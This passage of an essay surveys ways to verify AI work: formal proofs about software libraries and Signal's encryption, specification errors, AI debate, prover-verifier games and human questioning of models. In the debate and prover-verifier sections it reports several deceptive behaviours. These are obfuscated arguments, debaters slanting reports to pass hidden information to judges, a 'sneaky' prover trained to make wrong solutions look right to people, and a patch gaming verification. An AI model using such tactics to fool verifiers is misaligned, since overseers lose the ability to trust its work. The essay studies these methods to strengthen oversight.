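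A world model can also contradict itself, and then an AI can prove any plan safe. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a small example. An AI translator received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 · 5 = 45). Its Lean version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became vacuously true and therefore provable. A grid model that limits a cable to 100 megawatts in one place and implies 120 in another would have the same fault.

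AI often gets models wrong even when it only has to describe a program. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus report, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially returned the published description of Raft, the algorithm Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such models from leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

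Two large projects in late 2026 avoided this problem by proving theorems about compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs. The projects needed an accurate model of the processor, but not a correct compiler or an AI's description of the source code.

### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

The first was a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic announced it in October in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

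The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library. Testing software runs it again and again with different data and reports any crash. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a theorem, which has roughly this form:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally.

Exiting normally means the program doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail an *assertion*, a condition the programmer wrote into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. According to the Russian-language news site OpenNET (2026), the proofs totaled about 180 million lines, and a program of 18,000 instructions required around 600,000.

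EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains the limits of the guarantees. They cover 239 test programs, about two per library, and don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. Each program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so they run different compiled versions of these libraries, which the proofs don't cover.

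Several groups of people chose what to prove, most of them without knowing it. Anthropic and Theorem chose the size limit, the model of the computer and the general requirement that a program exit normally. The people who wrote the fuzz tests decided which parts of each library to call and which assertions to include. Software could convert their tests into specifications, so people had to do almost no new specification work for each library.

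The property was worth proving. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. In libexpat, a library that reads XML files, certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its reserved memory, an error that attackers often exploit.

### What a program can do wrong without crashing

Freedom from crashes is a *generic* property, because users want it from nearly every program, whatever its purpose, so it doesn't require the program to do anything useful. A version of libexpat that exited immediately without reading the file would meet the requirement.

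Repairs by an untrusted AI would need more care. A patch could remove a crash and pass verification by making a library reject every unusual file, which the original libraries don't do. Somebody would have to check that the patched library still did its job.

If the test has no assertions, the proof covers only crashes and memory errors. Assertions can add task-specific requirements. For example, if the test for a compression library asserts that decompressing a file restores the original, the proof covers that too. Two libraries on the same list may therefore have very different guarantees.

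Many serious faults violate only task-specific requirements. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same voucher twice. In the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, a device could similarly install the same key twice without crashing or misusing memory.

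Anthropic's October project also included two task-specific proofs. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Because this standard already existed, people didn't have to invent a definition of correctness.

The other concerned a new interpreter for part of Python. A proof showed that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython, the standard version of Python. The proof did not establish that the description was accurate, so the team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and about 850 programs gave different results. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases. This is a sensible way to validate a specification, but it requires a program that people already trust.

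### What "secure" means for Signal

The messaging service Signal is a better test of task-specific proof because its users depend on properties that are hard to define. In April 2026, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the nonprofit that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, a project to verify both Signal's protocol (the rules for exchanging encrypted messages) and the code that implements it. In a talk that month, de Moura said AI would even draft specifications, but confirming that they express what people meant "remains the human job".

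The foundation's contributions include VeriLib, a tool that connects each function in the code to the Lean proofs about it. According to slides by Tegmark, the tool also lists every axiom and unfinished proof, with a reason for each, so that users can see what they still have to trust.

Earlier work on Signal had included a generic property. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the company Cryspen describes helping to verify that new code, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, never *panics* (the Rust language's term for stopping when something goes wrong).

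In November, Google DeepMind published proofs of what Signal's encryption is for. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved four security properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker can't learn the secret key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** messages come from the person they appear to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
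- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again.

Secrecy is harder to state than freedom from crashes. A crash happens within a single run of a program, but a message is secret if an attacker couldn't tell that run from another with a different message. Some specification languages can't express such comparisons directly, including TLA+, which engineers use to design systems that do many things at once. A property in TLA+ describes a single sequence of states, such as a traffic light turning green, then yellow, then red. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that people who hope to verify AI's code this way first need a property to check, and that TLA+ can't express every property.

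Cryptographers also have to choose how to model the attacker. In a *symbolic* model, an encrypted message reveals nothing to anyone without the right key. The poker scheme that revealed whether a card was a square would therefore look secure in this model. A *computational* model allows any efficient attacker, as Goldwasser and Micali's definition does. Chaudhuri and colleagues give proofs in both kinds of model.

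An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the specification people had approved. The result has about 6.5 million lines of proof and about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, a ratio of 250 to 1. The trusted lines still number more than four times the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, but people can reuse some of them for other programs because they describe the processor.

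The proofs cover a compiled test program for conversations between two people, not all of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They also leave out group chats, the phone apps and key generation, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages even though every theorem was true. The proofs also don't cover side channels, such as clues from how long the encryption takes.

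The proofs revealed no new flaws in the parts they covered. This is less surprising given that experts had already studied Signal's protocol for years.

### Copying a specification from a standard

People can write a specification much more reliably when experts have already agreed on a standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company verifies its cryptographic library. The Lean specification follows the official US standard loop by loop, so cryptographers can compare the two line by line. The specification is also a program, so engineers can test it on inputs with known answers.

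Even a copied specification can be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with Cryspen, reports that the specification of Cryspen's verified library libcrux used the wrong rounding constant when it decompressed numbers. Programs often round a division by adding half the divisor first. To divide 7 by 4, for example, a program can compute (7 + 2)/4 and drop the remainder, which gives 2. If it adds 0 instead of 2, it gets 1.

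Symbolic Software isn't a neutral source, but anyone can compare the constant with the published standard. The mistake matters because Cryspen says libcrux's code for this standard is verified to be functionally correct, and had helped Signal's developers use that code.

Most of what people might want from a very capable AI has no precise standard of correctness. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that correctness gets harder to define the closer software is to its users. People can describe precisely what a database should do, but there is no formula for a good user interface. Keles also wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which of its properties have been proved. He thinks this has become more urgent because expert review used to catch empty claims of verification, and AI has multiplied the number of such claims.

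### Narrow properties or good behavior?

The projects of 2026 have the same three parts as the plan by Dalrymple and colleagues, though on a much smaller scale.

| | 123 libraries | Signal | A national power-grid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory | A processor and an attacker | Equipment, weather and people's behavior |
| Specification | The program exits normally | Four security properties | Acceptable effects on people |
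| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Decades of cryptography | Engineers, regulators and the public |
| Verifier | Rocq's kernel | Lean's kernel | Possibly the same kernels |

The best argument for narrow properties is that people can agree on them and use them everywhere, even against an AI that is far better than any human. If a program has no memory errors, an AI can't exploit one, however clever it is. That guarantee would be especially valuable for the software that confines and monitors AI systems. People wouldn't have to understand the AI's work to benefit, and they could reuse the same short specification for each new version. The guarantee would still depend on the processor behaving as the proof assumes.

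The best argument for specifying good behavior more fully is that people can't list every way an AI might cause harm. Each narrow property blocks one route, and an AI that learns to exploit gaps may find another. A specification of outcomes can block routes that nobody thought of. For example, suppose someone had tried to prove that an attacker could never read WPA2 traffic, using a formal model that covered the handshake and the encryption together. If the model allowed a key to be installed twice, the proof would have failed because of the KRACK attack, even if nobody had thought of that possibility.

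That advantage depends on having a good model and an outcome that people can define. Signal has both, because its security properties concern a limited system and cryptographers have spent decades improving the definitions. People lack such a model and definition for "acceptable effects on people", so a full specification of good behavior is a poor target for now. Generic properties are a good starting point but can't replace requirements for the task itself. When people can't write down a task's goals, they would have to rely at least partly on someone's judgment.

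For a power grid, engineers could start with a few outcomes they already agree on. Operators commonly plan so that the grid keeps working if any single major component fails. An AI could prove that its plan meets this rule in a model of the network. In a grid with 1,000 power lines, the proof would cover 1,000 single-line failures. A storm can easily bring down two lines at once, but the proof would have to cover the 499,500 possible pairs of line failures only if engineers had included them in the specification.

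## Can a human or trained judge replace a written verifier?

Engineers can write down the rule that a power grid must survive the loss of any one line, but probably not everything they mean by a good plan. They could leave the rest to a judge, either a person or a model trained to judge as people would. But a superhuman AI's work may be too long or too difficult to judge directly. Researchers have proposed three main ways to help the judge: debates between models, games in which a prover and a verifier train together, and a many-round version of those games called neural interactive proofs.

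### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a judge settles the point on which they end up disagreeing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

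The standard of correctness here is human judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat it as an oracle, as Chen and colleagues later did. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. The correct answer is whatever someone would get by following this plan and asking people whether each study is flawed. The simplest version of the protocol has three steps:

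1. Model A carries out the plan and writes down every step, including what people would say about each study.
2. Model B either accepts the result or names one step it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of a debate the judge has to read and concludes that very few human judgments can be enough even for complex tasks.

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so in a fuller version A predicts, say, that 75% of raters would call it flawed. If B objects, raters vote, and A wins if the result is close enough to 75%. The number of votes doesn't grow with the length of the work, but the paper's constants require about 20 million votes on the disputed step, even when the final answer is no more sensitive than the individual judgments. A practical version would use far fewer votes and give up the proven error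 bound.

An honest B can defeat any dishonest A, but the guarantee also depends on someone supplying an honest B that can find the error. The divisor verifier needs no opponent. Chen and colleagues object that the two models may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful. After training, no person judges the debates, and A's answer stands unless B objects. The 2023 paper also leaves open what happens when the human judgments are wrong on some questions.

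### Errors that nobody can find

The 2023 protocol requires A to write out an argument that people could check in full. Debates that examine one part at a time avoid this requirement, but a dishonest model can exploit them. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both models can quickly determine that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. B knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

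In the 2025 protocol, B no longer has to find the error:

1. A breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. B estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. A picks one of them and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way until they reach a question that a person can judge.

A earns rewards for exposing errors in B's estimates. For the ten ranges, B can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true. A doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't find an estimate that is far off.

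The protocol works best for arguments in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. If two-thirds of all studies support a drug, for example, a few flawed ones won't change the majority. But the claim that a power grid survives each of 1,000 possible line failures is false if even one causes a blackout. B might give each failure only a 0.1% chance of causing a blackout and still be nearly certain that one of them would. For such arguments, the protocol may reject a correct claim, or it saves little work compared with checking every part. Written verifiers handle these arguments better because a program can check all 1,000 cases.

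Soundness now holds only on average over the questions, not for every answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) names this as a limitation and offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The 2025 theorem was also wrong as first stated, because its definition of stability, the condition on small doubts, was faulty. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the mistake.

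Even a debate with the right verdict can mislead the judge about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater can usually win with many arguments and can choose the one that also serves another goal. In their mathematical model, a debater slants each report so slightly that it doesn't lose the debate, but the information it passes to the judge this way adds up over the rounds. They propose an extra check for persistent slants, which limits the tactic but doesn't rule it out. A program that checks two coefficients can't be influenced this way.

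### Training the verifier along with the prover

In a *prover–verifier game*, the judge is a trained model. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to say yes, even when the correct answer is no. In one experiment, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's location, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the most convincing location it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

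The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information to catch false claims. If the verifier commits first, without knowing which question will come, the game's equilibria are in theory exactly the complete and sound protocols. This is a good argument for fixing the rules before the prover starts work, as in Comparator, where the user writes the Challenge file first.

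Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried a version of this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trained a larger model to play both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that it rated highly. After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training had also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

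Neural interactive proofs let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that the trained prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when the verifier achieves the best possible worst-case result. Ordinary training improves the average case instead. In their main experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince GPT-4o-mini that Python programs met their descriptions. Half of the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

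| Design | Source of the standard | What remains of soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Human judgment of single steps | Holds if an able, honest opponent takes part |
| Prover–verifier games | Examples with known answers | A low error rate against the attacks tried |
| Neural interactive proofs | Examples with known answers | A theorem about the worst case, but only measured accuracy in practice |

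All the experiments with trained verifiers relied on a written standard. A program compared the math answers with an answer key, and test cases determined which Python programs had bugs. For a task that nobody can specify, people would have to label the examples themselves.

### How many questions can a person check?

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc set out conditions under which a person who questions a model counts as a verifier, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A false claim must have a known chance of failing each check, whatever the model replies. The person must carry out each check correctly with a known probability, even when tired and even if the model's answers are confusing. There must also be time for enough checks. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c, then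 it passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

In their example, an organizer asks an AI for a conference schedule without conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as keeping a certain speaker's two sessions from overlapping. The organizer picks a requirement at random and compares the entries the AI cites with the records. If just one requirement fails, a random check misses it 99% of the time. If the organizer catches the failure in 90% of the checks that do land on it (c = 0.9), a bad schedule has a 1 − 0.9 · 0.01 = 99.1% chance of passing each check. To keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organizer needs 332 passed checks in a row, but in the example the organizer can do only 20 before getting tired. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker. More checks also give the organizer more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake.

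Splitting the work into small checks helps if each one is much easier. Suppose someone checks the product of two tables of numbers, each with 20 rows and 20 columns. Multiplying them again would reveal any error if done correctly, but under the paper's assumptions the person slips 6.2% of the time. Five quick random tests, each of which would miss a wrong product at most half the time, take the same total effort and lower the risk to 3.3%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how reliably people do such checks.

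In this theory, a person replaces the checking program but not the specification. The organizer had a complete list of requirements before asking the first question. Zhang and colleagues exclude matters of taste and contested judgments, where an unwritten standard would be most useful.

### When the judge is out of its depth

A judge also has to know enough to ask good questions. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested this with pairs of existing models, without further training. The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five claims. The verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The researchers counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

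They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 harder ones from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. Zhang and colleagues later worked out how often the verifiers had accepted right and wrong first answers.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% |
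| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% |

On the harder test, Haiku's approval did not indicate that an answer was right. The answers it accepted were right 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Gemini's approval was still informative, since 59.0% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. For a third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Sedoc and colleagues report a difference of only 4.3 points, but the later paper found that the records for this pair lack the data needed to calculate it.

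So the method failed when the verifier was too weak for the questions, not on hard questions in general. Even Gemini accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. Newer models may judge better, but they will also have to judge harder work from stronger provers.

These provers were mostly defending answers they had chosen themselves. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of the answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%. These rates are reassuring for a small verifier, but nobody had trained Sonnet to fool Haiku.

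Sedoc and colleagues suggest that when the gap between accepted and other answers disappears, this can warn people that a verifier has reached its limit, even if they have no known answers. But calculating the gap requires the right answers, so on work that nobody can check, people would have had trouble telling Haiku's useless approvals from its useful ones.

### Dividing the work between judges and programs

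People can split a task between a program and human judges. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, a program checks the computation, and people check a random sample of the model's predictions of human judgments. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, and the verdict on it can be wrong only if at least 1% of these predictions are wrong. Then 300 random checks will catch a wrong verdict with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A contract with a million passages would need no more checks. Guan and colleagues also avoid relying on an honest opponent, by having people return an AI to an earlier point in a conversation and ask it something else.

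Sampling doesn't work if a single bad passage can ruin the contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single prover can avoid this problem for every computation. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. The majority vote guards against human error, but a dishonest prover could change the result for one passage by misreporting two of its three answers, only 2 of the 30,000 in total.

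Judges could instead help settle the specification before the prover starts, by accepting or rejecting example grid plans that satisfy a draft. Once engineers agreed on a final version, a proof assistant's kernel would check whether a plan meets it. A judge's mistake would still end up in the specification, but other people could find it there and correct it for all later plans.

Judges would still assess some requirements, such as whether it is fair for a village to lose power before a factory does. The proof would cover the line failures, and the judges would compare only plans that had passed. This limits the harm a bad judgment can do. But if developers also train the prover on the judges' verdicts, it may learn to make unfair plans look fair, much as the sneaky prover learned to make wrong solutions look right.
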